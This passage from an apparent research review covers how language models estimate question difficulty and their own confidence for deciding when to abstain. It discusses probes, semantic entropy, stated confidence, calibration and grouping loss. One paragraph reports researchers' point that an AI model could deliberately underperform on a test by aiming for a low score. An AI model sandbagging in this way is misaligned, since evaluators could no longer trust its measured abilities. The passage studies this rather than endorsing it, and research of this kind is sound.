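This matters most for questions near the answer threshold. Suppose a developer labels a question "abstain" if fewer than half of the sampled answers are correct. A question with a true success rate of 0.6 should be labeled "answer", but it has a 17% chance of being mislabeled with ten samples and about a 6% chance with fifty. If the true rate is 0.2, all ten sampled answers will be wrong 11% of the time, so ten failures don't prove that the model can't answer a question.

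The estimate also depends on what counts as success. If a model is right 30% of the time on a single attempt, at least one of five attempts will be right 83% of the time. Programmers who can test five candidate solutions may care about the second number. But for a chatbot that shows its user one answer, labels based on the best of five attempts would mark as safe many questions that the model usually gets wrong.

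Success rates measure whether a particular model can answer a particular question, which is what matters for abstention. But they require a known correct answer, and if the answer key is wrong, a capable model will appear to fail every time. Sampling is also slow, especially with models that reason at length.

### Predicting difficulty from a model's activations

A linear probe avoids both drawbacks once someone has trained it. While a language model processes a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. Researchers record the list at one of the last positions in the prompt, when the model has processed the whole question but has not yet generated any of its answer. The probe then computes a weighted sum:

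predicted difficulty = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_D h_D,

where the h values are the activations and the w values are weights. To train the probe, researchers take questions whose difficulty they already know and adjust the weights until the sums match it as closely as possible. The language model itself does not change. If the target is simply right or wrong, an S-shaped curve converts the sum into a probability.

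*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used probes to compare human difficulty with a model's own success rate. The researchers chose the competition problems from *Easy2Hard-Bench* because these come with students' results, and they measured each model's success rates by sampling its answers to the same problems. They trained the probes on 640 problems, used 160 more to pick the best layer and position, and tested on the remaining 2,975. Their baseline made predictions from weighted word counts instead of activations. The rank correlations were as follows.

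| | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B, medium | GPT-OSS-20B, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty: probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty: word counts | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Own success rate: probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Own success rate: word counts | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

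Human difficulty was easier to read out than the model's own success rate, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 against 0.40 to 0.64. Much of the human figure comes from vocabulary and topic, since word counts alone reach 0.72 to 0.74. Noisy labels may also have lowered the correlations for GPT-OSS-20B, because Lugoloobi and colleagues could take only five samples per problem for that model. But the gap is also clear for the Qwen models, for which they took fifty.

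A high correlation with human difficulty is of little use if human difficulty is a poor predictor of the model's errors. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that the probe for the model's own success predicted which problems GPT-OSS-20B would get wrong better than the students' difficulty scores did, at all three reasoning levels.

More reasoning made the model more accurate and its failures harder to predict. On three other mathematics benchmarks, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy, based on the most common of five answers, rose from 86.6% at low reasoning to 92.0% at high reasoning, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. One plausible reason is that the probe uses only the prompt, and with long reasoning the outcome depends more on what the model generates afterwards. Lugoloobi and colleagues instead point out that at higher settings the model wrote more on problems that people find hard, even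 when it could solve them reliably.

The size of that fall is uncertain. A small neural network in place of the weighted sum reached 0.76 at high reasoning, so most of the information may still be there in a more complicated form. But on the competition problems, the same kind of network ranked success rates far worse than the linear probe did, with a correlation of 0.11. One of the three benchmarks, AIME 2025, has only 30 questions, and GPT-OSS-20B got 28 of them right at high reasoning, which leaves two failures from which to calculate an AUROC.

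An earlier study, Lugoloobi and Russell's *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), probed 60 models and found a similar gap. The best correlations for human difficulty were 0.88 on competition mathematics and 0.81 on programming problems. The best correlation was only 0.58 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems whose difficulty labels came from other language models' results. But the questions differed as well as the source of the labels, so easier or more uniform questions could have explained the gap. The 2026 study avoided this problem by using the same questions for both sources of labels.

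Lugoloobi and Russell also tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model during reinforcement learning on mathematics. As the model improved, probes for human difficulty became more accurate and probes for model-derived difficulty became less accurate. They conclude that human labels provide the more stable signal. For abstention, this stability is also a drawback, because a label that does not change as the model improves cannot mark the limit of what the model can do.

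Probes work outside mathematics too. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for predicting whether a model's first attempt at a program would pass its tests, compared with 0.657 from prompt length alone. But good predictions don't show that a model monitors its own ability. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe applied 48 tokens into a model's reasoning predicted whether its eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, but across different questions, visible features of the question predicted correctness about as well. A probe may largely be detecting types of question that the model tends to fail. Such a probe is adequate for filtering familiar questions but could easily fail on unfamiliar ones. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test whether a probe trained on mathematics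 also works on code.

### Where people and models disagree

Some of the best data on human difficulty comes from the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, in which players make as many words as they can from seven letters, always including a particular one. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) compares results from 10,000 players for each of 58 puzzles with results on the same puzzles from models in three families, run in 39 configurations. The rank correlation between how often people missed a word and how often a model missed it ranged from 0.28 to 0.42.

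Some words were much harder for the models than for the players. About 91% of players found "data", but the models missed it 94% of the time. They also nearly always missed "papa" and "loll". Tuck and Verma suspect that models avoid unusual letter patterns even when the rules allow them. The players could use hints, which made the words somewhat easier for them, and leaving a word off a list is not the same as giving a wrong answer. Even so, the human results alone would not have shown that "data" was hard for the models.

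In exams, by contrast, the disagreement is mostly over questions that are hard for students but easy for models. Li and colleagues found that, of the third of medical licensing questions that students found hardest, 70% were each solved by over 90% of the models. For SAT mathematics the figure was 32%. Questions that most models failed made up at most 1.3% of the easiest third for students in each of the four exams. The researchers also estimated how hard each question was for the models by fitting the Rasch model to their answers. These estimates had a rank correlation with student difficulty of 0.13 in medicine and 0.39 in SAT mathematics. The medical figure is low partly because about three-quarters of the questions were solved by nearly all the models, which left little variation to compare.

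Simple features of a question are no more dependable. Kordi and colleagues compared their model-based difficulties with school grade, expert ratings, question length and similar measures, and found that most correlations were weak. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 in GSM8K but −0.08 in MATH. Longer answers went with harder questions in MATH (0.56) but with easier ones in the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro (−0.28). *RIDE* (2025), which estimated difficulty from the answers of 35 models to mathematics problems, found a correlation of 0.34 with human ratings.

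Ding and colleagues are more optimistic. They showed people pairs of questions and asked which was harder. For GSM8K, the majority's choice usually matched the difficulty ranking fitted from models' results. But only five people judged each pair, and many participants said the science and common-sense questions were hard to rank. Agreement seems highest where difficulty comes from the amount of arithmetic, which people can see.

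Models agree with one another about which questions are hard more than they agree with people. In the Spelling Bee study, the average correlation between models on puzzle difficulty was 0.46, higher than any model's correlation with the human players, although the first correlation was measured across whole puzzles and the second across words. A developer who cannot sample answers from the target model would therefore probably estimate difficulty better from other models' results than from students'.

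### Which questions each measure can label

The choice of measure determines what a model would learn from the labels.

| Measure | Can label | Cannot label |
|---|---|---|
| Human test results | Questions that most people fail | Questions that a particular model fails |
| People's expectations | Errors likely to surprise users | How often those errors occur |
| Results from many models | Questions that are hard for models in general | One model's unusual strengths and gaps |
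| A model's difficulty rating | Some of the very hardest questions | Differences among easy and medium questions |
| The model's own success rate | Questions that this model usually gets wrong | Questions without a known answer; close cases when K is small |
| A probe for the model's own success | New questions similar to its training questions | Unfamiliar types of question |

The model's own success rate is the natural basis for choosing which training questions should have "I don't know" as the desired reply. Labels based on student results would teach a model to decline hundreds of medical questions that it can answer (over-abstention), and would not identify the easy-looking questions that it gets wrong. Human difficulty is useful for testing the finished model. A safe operating area only helps if users can tell whether their question falls inside it, and they can judge human difficulty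 much more easily than a model's success rate.

Success rates also go out of date when a model's reasoning setting changes. Longer reasoning raised GPT-OSS-20B's success rate from 86.6% to 92.0%, eliminating roughly two in five of its failures. If a developer labelled questions at the low setting and then deployed the model at the high one, many questions that it could now answer would still be labelled as ones to decline.

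## Measuring how confident the model is

A developer can calculate success rates for training questions, whose answers are known, but not for a user's new question. There, the system has to rely on confidence, the model's own estimate of whether its answer is or will be right. Apart from training a probe, developers commonly obtain this estimate in four ways: they read the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer, ask the model whether the answer is true, check whether repeated answers agree, or ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

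### The probability of the answer's words

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or word fragment). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give 0.68. Longer answers get lower products, so researchers often average the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which in this example is equivalent to about 0.88 per token. This measure takes almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the probabilities, but some companies do not release them to customers.

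Token probabilities work best when each possible answer is a single token. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The largest models assigned well-calibrated probabilities to the letters. The researchers would not expect this to hold for free-form answers, because a model divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

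*CALIBER* (2026) points out that even a single token's probability estimates how likely that token is to come next, not whether the answer is correct. Training a model to follow instructions can make this probability a worse guide to correctness. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that many instruction-trained models put nearly all their probability on one option, whatever the question, so right and wrong answers get almost the same score. Calibration was also worse on multi-step reasoning than on factual recall.

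Kadavath and colleagues had already found that models trained with human feedback were poorly calibrated, and they largely fixed this by raising the temperature to 2.5, which flattens the probabilities. At that temperature, a model that favours one of two options by 99% to 1% would favour it by only 86% to 14%. This makes the probabilities more realistic, but with two options it doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence.

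Confidence is also hard to measure when a model reasons before answering. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning for the opposite answer. When the model switched its answer, it still gave the new one a probability close to 1. The probability therefore measures how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, so it can be high even when the reasoning is flawed.

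Using the probabilities of the reasoning itself avoids this problem, but the results depend on how the model was trained. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), a fine-tuned Qwen model had higher token confidence in correct reasoning than in incorrect reasoning through almost the entire process. In a version trained with reinforcement learning, the difference appeared only after the model had committed to an approach. In a third version, confidence could be higher in incorrect reasoning. A developer who retrains a model should therefore recheck any cutoff based on these probabilities.

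### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues also had models judge their own answers. They first had the model answer a question, then showed it the question and the proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to (A). Computing it requires one extra pass through the model to produce a single token.

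Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding 20 examples improved the calibration more than the ranking. The researchers also tried showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them. When the question was who the third US president was, for example, the model saw James Monroe, John Adams, George Washington and Thomas Jefferson (twice), and had to judge whether James Monroe was correct. Seeing the alternatives helped considerably on short answers but less on computer programs and written solutions to mathematics problems.

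Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct much more often than answers overall, and the difference grew with model size. But a model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question may also lack the knowledge to check its answer. Models of every size were best at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from small models, presumably because small models make more obvious mistakes.

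### Agreement among sampled answers

Another approach is to ask the same question several times, because a model that is guessing will often give different answers. The simplest confidence score is the share of answers that match the most common one. This works for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but free-form answers can differ in wording and still mean the same thing.

Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, groups the answers by meaning first. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the steps. The system samples K answers and uses a second model to check, for each pair, whether each answer implies the other. If so, the two go into the same group. The share of answers in group k is

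p_k = (number of answers in group k) / K,

and the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p_k log p_k.

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one. The entropy is 0.80 with natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if they all differed, so a higher value means lower confidence.

Ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one answer, plus the comparisons between them.

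Agreement and success rate both come from counting sampled answers, but they can differ sharply. If a model has a firm misconception and gives the same wrong answer ten times, its success rate is 0% and its agreement is 100%. Agreement measures how decided the model is, so it misses this kind of error. *Semantic Energy* (2025) explains that entropy only compares the model's possible answers with one another, so it doesn't show whether the favoured one is true.

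Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They took the model's most probable answer to each question and sampled 15 more. They counted a wrong answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples meant the same thing as it did. They tested how well several signals separated correct answers from self-consistent errors and from other errors, using four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of trivia and science questions. The table gives the range of AUROCs across models and question sets.

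| Signal | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Of the three signals that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting the first kind of error and the worst at detecting the second. This failure is partly built into the test, because an error counts as self-consistent only if the samples agree, and that agreement makes the entropy as low as possible. The other signals also got worse on the second kind, although the definition doesn't force them to. A model's repeated mistakes therefore seem to resemble its correct answers in several ways.

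Larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more. If that trend continues in newer models, checking agreement between samples will miss a growing share of the remaining mistakes. More knowledge may not prevent self-consistent errors either. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents wrong answers with high token probability and low semantic entropy on questions whose correct answers the model knew.

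Different models tend to make different self-consistent errors, so a second model can help detect them. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues improved detection by adding a probe on a second model's activations.

### Confidence stated as a number

The easiest method is to ask the model for a confidence score from 0 to 100 along with its answer. This takes only a few extra tokens and works with any chatbot, even one that hides its token probabilities.

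Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared stated confidence with agreement between samples in three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. When they took several samples, they averaged the stated confidence of those that gave the most common answer. They also tested a combined score, which averages that confidence with the share of samples that gave the most common answer. For example, if two samples agree and state 90% and 80%, the combined score is (1 + 0.85)/2, or about 0.93. These are the average AUROCs.

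| Signal | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities, law and business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 2 samples | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both, 8 samples | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining agreement and stated confidence from two samples worked better than using either signal alone with eight. Two samples can only agree or disagree, so stated confidence supplies the finer distinctions. The general pattern had exceptions, such as law, where eight samples gave an AUROC of 0.67 for agreement but only 0.59 for stated confidence.

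The confidence scores that models state are often much too high. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six recent models 41 questions about financial documents, three times each. With only the relevant documents available, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of at least 90 for all 123 of its answers. Its average was 98.5, but only 83% of the answers were correct. Anthropic's Fable 5 was better calibrated. It stated at least 90 for 97 of its answers, with an average of 94.5, and 95% of those were correct. The automatic grader sometimes rejected correct answers because of their format, so the true overconfidence is probably smaller. But even with perfect grading, a cutoff would do little to separate correct answers from wrong ones if nearly every score is 98 or 99.

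Not all models are overconfident. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a multiple-choice test of frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score and was consistently underconfident. Larger models and more reasoning generally improved calibration, but newer models did not always do better than older ones.

### Before and after an attempt

All of these methods can assess an existing answer. Sometimes knowing the chance of success in advance is more useful, for example before an AI agent spends an hour on a programming task. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict this chance from the question alone, and called the prediction P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". The training target was the model's success rate over 30 sampled answers to each trivia question. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. On other tasks, the AUROC ranged from 0.93 for arithmetic to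 0.61 for predicting the last word of a passage.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of success, without special training. In their first experiment, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families gave estimates for 1,140 Python programming tasks and separately attempted the tasks. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning so that models could not solve a task before giving their estimate. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they could do. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and appeared to be getting better at these predictions, while the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

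In the second experiment, a model was offered nine paid contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. It could see the results of its earlier contracts. Success earned $1 and failure lost $1, so the answer threshold was 50%. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model had a 50% chance of being able to do each one. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The researchers ran 512 such sequences.

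The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high. A model that estimates an 80% chance of success is justified in accepting a contract, but if the real chance is 50%, the contract is worth nothing on average. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after failures and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts and made a profit, although it got no better at telling feasible tasks from infeasible ones. Its estimates had ranked the tasks usefully from the start, but it had accepted too many contracts to benefit from the ranking.

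In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 multi-step software repairs and gave a new estimate after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident even as they learned more about the task, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Reasoning models did no better than the others. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) cites similar evidence that long reasoning can improve a model's answers while making its self-assessment worse.

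Barkan and colleagues point out that better self-knowledge in models could also help people misuse AI. A failed step in a cyberattack may alert the victim, so an agent that predicts and avoids such failures is more dangerous. A model that hid its abilities by aiming for a particular low test score would also need to predict which questions it could answer. If it were overconfident, it would score below its target, perhaps noticeably.

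Models released since then are still overconfident about hard tasks. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success on command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. All the models lowered their estimates on the harder of the two benchmarks, but not by enough to be accurate.

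The gap was even larger in research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. They excluded unsuitable ones and compared its forecasts with the results on the remaining 87. Its average forecast was 62%, but it resolved only nine, or 10%. Still, it resolved four of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with five of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.71, although nine successes are too few for a precise figure. These forecasts could help someone decide which conjecture to try first, but applying a 50% threshold would mean attempting all 87.

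Whether confidence is more informative before or after an attempt seems to depend on the task. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel et al., 2026) gave three models 100 difficult software tasks. Another copy of each model estimated the chance of success, either from the task alone or after seeing the finished code.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
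|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the code seemed to make the estimates slightly less informative, though the differences are small and could be due to chance. In one case, the reviewer estimated a 45% chance of success before seeing the code, because the task required an exact setting name that it couldn't look up. It raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a plausible solution, but the solution failed.

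By contrast, *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models as agents acting in an environment, and all eight judged their own success more accurately after the task than before, though still too optimistically. *Last Step Matters* (2026) likewise found that confidence early in a long task predicted failure weakly, and that confidence at the last step predicted it better. One likely reason for the disagreement is that the reviewers in the software study could read the code but not run it, so they saw a convincing-looking solution without much evidence that it worked.

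Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence but cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates about equally for good and bad solutions, so rescaling the original estimates would have worked better. The other two models lowered their estimates more for bad solutions than for good ones, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Ratings of effort and ability

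It may be better to ask a model about something other than its confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate their confidence, effort, understanding, ability, pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to their goals from 1 to 10. The researchers test only whether these ratings predict errors and do not claim that models experience any of these things.

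Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure at least as well as confidence did, while ratings of pleasantness, self-esteem and goals were of little use. On standard tasks, the best single rating had an AUROC 10.1 percentage points higher than confidence for proprietary models and 8.4 points higher for open ones. On hard tasks, it was 6.7 and 8.9 points higher. These figures somewhat overstate the advantage, because they use whichever rating turned out best for each model. Effort also added more information to confidence than any other rating did, and it was less over-optimistic.

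Effort was the most informative rating when a question required reasoning, but confidence and ability were more often the most informative when it required recalling a fact. This is plausible, since a model can recall a wrong date with as little effort as a right one.

Effort ratings look more useful than the difficulty ratings Akimitsu collected, which barely distinguished easy questions from medium ones. One difference is that the models rated effort after answering. Effort ratings also seem to reflect more than the question itself, since larger models reported less effort on the same tasks, and the ratings still helped predict errors after the researchers accounted for response length and an outside rating of difficulty.

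On the hard tasks, Bhattacharyya and colleagues also asked the models for ratings in advance and allowed them to abstain. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28% of the questions right when it had to answer every one. When it could abstain, 35% of its answers were right if it first considered its confidence, 39% if it considered effort, and 42% if it considered confidence, effort and ability together. Gemini 3.0 Flash's accuracy rose only from 52% to 53%, because it rarely abstained even when its ratings contained useful warnings.

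## Combining difficulty and confidence in one decision

A model's confidence is supposed to match its chance of being right, so it should already reflect how hard the question is. Difficulty is useful as a second signal only if confidence does not fully reflect it.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 easy questions and 30 of 100 hard ones correctly, but reports a confidence of 0.6 every time. The model is calibrated overall, because 120 of its 200 answers, or 60%, are correct. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, the answer threshold is 0.75. A system that uses only confidence abstains on all 200 questions and scores 0. A system that also uses difficulty can answer the easy questions and abstain on the hard ones. It scores 90 − 30 = 60 points, with a coverage of 50% and a selective risk of 10%.

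Difficulty also helps when the threshold is low. If a wrong answer loses only 1 point, the threshold is 0.5, and the system that uses only confidence answers everything and scores 120 − 80 = 40. The system that also uses difficulty answers only the easy questions and scores 90 − 10 = 80. Knowing the difficulty changes the decision at any threshold between 0.3 and 0.9. Both systems answer everything below that range and abstain on everything above it.

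Now suppose the model reports 0.9 on the easy questions and 0.3 on the hard ones. Its confidence is calibrated within each group, so difficulty adds nothing. In general, difficulty adds no information about correctness if

P(correct | confidence, difficulty) = P(correct | confidence).

Confidence can satisfy this condition without being calibrated. If a model is right 70% of the time when it reports 0.95, on both easy and hard questions, a single curve can correct its scores. The model that always reports 0.6 needs a separate curve for each group. These curves convert 0.6 to 0.9 for easy questions and to 0.3 for hard ones, which raises the AUROC from 0.5 to 0.81.

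### Errors that overall calibration hides

The technical name for this problem is grouping loss. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, divide the expected Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss.

Calibration loss measures how far each confidence level is from the average accuracy at that level. Grouping loss measures how much the true chances of being right vary among answers with the same confidence. Irreducible loss is the uncertainty that would remain even if those chances were known. In the example, if every easy question has a 90% chance of a right answer and every hard one has a 30% chance, the calibration loss is 0, the grouping loss is 0.09 and the irreducible loss is 0.15, for a total of 0.24. Taking difficulty into account would eliminate the grouping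 loss.

Researchers don't know the true chance that a model will answer a real question correctly, so they divide questions into groups and measure how much accuracy differs between them. This gives only a lower bound on grouping loss, because questions within a group may still have different chances of being answered correctly. *Beyond calibration* (2022) used this method on image and text classifiers and found substantial differences even after recalibration. For ConvNeXt, an image classifier, grouping loss was larger than calibration loss.

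Chen and colleagues found the same problem in language models. They asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and measured its confidence by the agreement between its sampled answers. Overall, its confidence was close to its accuracy, but the match was worse for people with few links to their Wikipedia pages and very poor for almost all the Indian and Chinese people in the set.

To correct this, the researchers used a decision tree to divide questions into eight groups according to the model's activations, then fitted a separate calibration curve to each group. They compared this method with fitting a single curve to all questions, across 17 combinations of model, confidence measure and question type. Separate curves gave a better (lower) Brier score every time, but the median reduction was only about 4%, and the largest was 22%. The method had no advantage on open-ended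 questions, such as why the sky is blue.

*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) points out that pooling all subjects lets easy ones with high accuracy dominate the average, which hides poor calibration in the harder subjects, where reliable confidence matters most.

### How confidence changes with difficulty

People tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) reports the same effect in 11 language models. One of its tests, LifeEval, measures difficulty without relying on anyone's opinion. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, guesses the age at death, and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life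 tables give the actual probability.

With a margin of 1 year, the models reported an average confidence of 34.2%, but their guesses had only a 9.6% chance of being right. With a margin of 20 years, they reported 80.5%, and their guesses had a 92.0% chance of being right. Their confidence rose only about half as much as their chance of being right. A model that reported exactly these averages would mistakenly answer the hardest questions at a threshold of 0.3 and mistakenly decline the easiest at 0.85.

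The effect varied greatly between models. Michael and colleagues calculated how steeply each model's overconfidence rose with difficulty. A slope of 0 means overconfidence is the same at every difficulty, and a slope near 1 means confidence hardly changes as questions get harder. The average slope was 0.17 for the five reasoning models and 0.73 for the six others. It was 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1 and almost 1 for Claude Haiku 3. On this task, using difficulty as well as confidence to decide when to decline would therefore help Claude Haiku 3 a lot and DeepSeek-R1 very little.

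Good results on LifeEval may not carry over to other questions. The margin in a LifeEval question makes its difficulty obvious, but difficulty is harder to recognise in most questions. Some models may also have seen the life tables in training.

It may also be possible to make a model's confidence more responsive to difficulty. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found that the confidence of three models varied less with difficulty than people's does. When they asked for confidence before the answer, in a separate request, the models were less overconfident and responded to difficulty more as people do. If such a method worked perfectly, a separate difficulty signal would be unnecessary.

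### A threshold that depends on difficulty

A developer who has both signals can combine them by fitting a logistic curve to questions with known answers:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × confidence + c × difficulty)).

The system answers when this probability exceeds L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. Solving for confidence gives the equivalent rule

confidence > (ln L − a − c × difficulty) / b,

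provided that b is positive. If harder questions are less likely to be answered correctly at the same confidence, c is negative and the required confidence rises with difficulty. If c is close to zero, the same cutoff works for every question.

Whether combining ratings predicts failure better than confidence alone depends on how the ratings are weighted. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tried several ways of combining models' ratings of their confidence, effort, ability and four other qualities. Compared with using confidence alone, simply averaging the ratings reduced the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.12 on average. Gradient boosting, a method that learned from known results how to use each rating, raised it by 0.05 to 0.17.

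The rule also needs a difficulty score for each new question. Human test results are rarely available and may not match the model's errors, as Tuck and Verma found on word puzzles. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), the error rates of some reasoning models rose less than 0.4 points for each one-point rise in students' error rates. A model's own difficulty rating is also risky. Akimitsu found that irrelevant passages did the most damage on problems the models rated as easy, where this rule would require the least confidence.

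### Testing a threshold at each level of human difficulty

Human difficulty can instead serve to test a confidence threshold. In *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (2025), Yael Moros-Daval, a co-author of the study by Zhou and colleagues, applies an ordinary confidence threshold but checks the results separately at each level of human difficulty to find a safe operating area.

Overall figures cannot show whether users can trust every answer a system gives to easy questions. Suppose two systems each receive 100 easy and 100 hard questions, answer 120 of them and get 12 wrong. Both have a coverage of 60% and a selective risk of 10%. If the first makes all 12 errors on easy questions and the second makes all 12 on hard ones, users can trust every answer to an easy question only from the second.

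Moros-Daval illustrates the idea with a LLaMA model doing addition. Plots for thresholds from 0 to 100, in steps of 10, show the shares of correct, avoidant and incorrect responses from the easiest sums to the hardest. A safe operating area would appear as a range of difficulty with no incorrect responses. The plot for the threshold needed to create one would also show how far avoidant responses replace correct ones.

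This is a two-page account of work in progress. It does not specify which LLaMA model or confidence measure produced the plots, and it gives no figures for the size of any safe operating area. Moros-Daval does not appear to have published fuller results since. Addition is also a favourable case, because counting carries gives a difficulty score for any new sum, while most questions people ask a chatbot have no similar feature to count.

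### What models rely on when they abstain

Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied which signals models already use without extra training. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, describes an experiment in four phases. The researchers took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA and gave each four options, one of them correct. They focused on GPT-4o and repeated most of the work with Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The models replied with an option number and were not asked to reason first.

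In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option and calibrated it using 1,000 other questions. In a separate request, they showed each model its answer and asked it to choose one of ten descriptions of its confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

In the second phase, the models could abstain by choosing a fifth option. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. The accuracy figures below for answered questions come from the published shares of correct and incorrect answers.

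| Model | Accuracy when it had to answer | Questions declined when it could abstain | Accuracy on the questions it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 57% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 27% | 57% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 68% | 82% | 77% |
| Qwen 80B | 66% | 44% | 71% |

GPT-4o answered more accurately but answered far fewer questions. Its wrong answers fell from 36.3% to 13.4% of all questions, and its right answers fell from 63.7% to 30.0%, so it lost about 1.5 right answers for every wrong one it avoided. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns none, this raises the score only when a wrong answer loses more than about 1.5 points. When a wrong answer loses more than about 2.2 points, abstaining on every question would score even better.

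To find out what determined these choices, Kumaran and colleagues fitted the model

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty)),

using confidence from the first phase, when abstaining was impossible. Their difficulty score was GPT-4o's accuracy over 20 runs with the options in different orders, so a high score means an easy question. It does not measure how hard people find the question.

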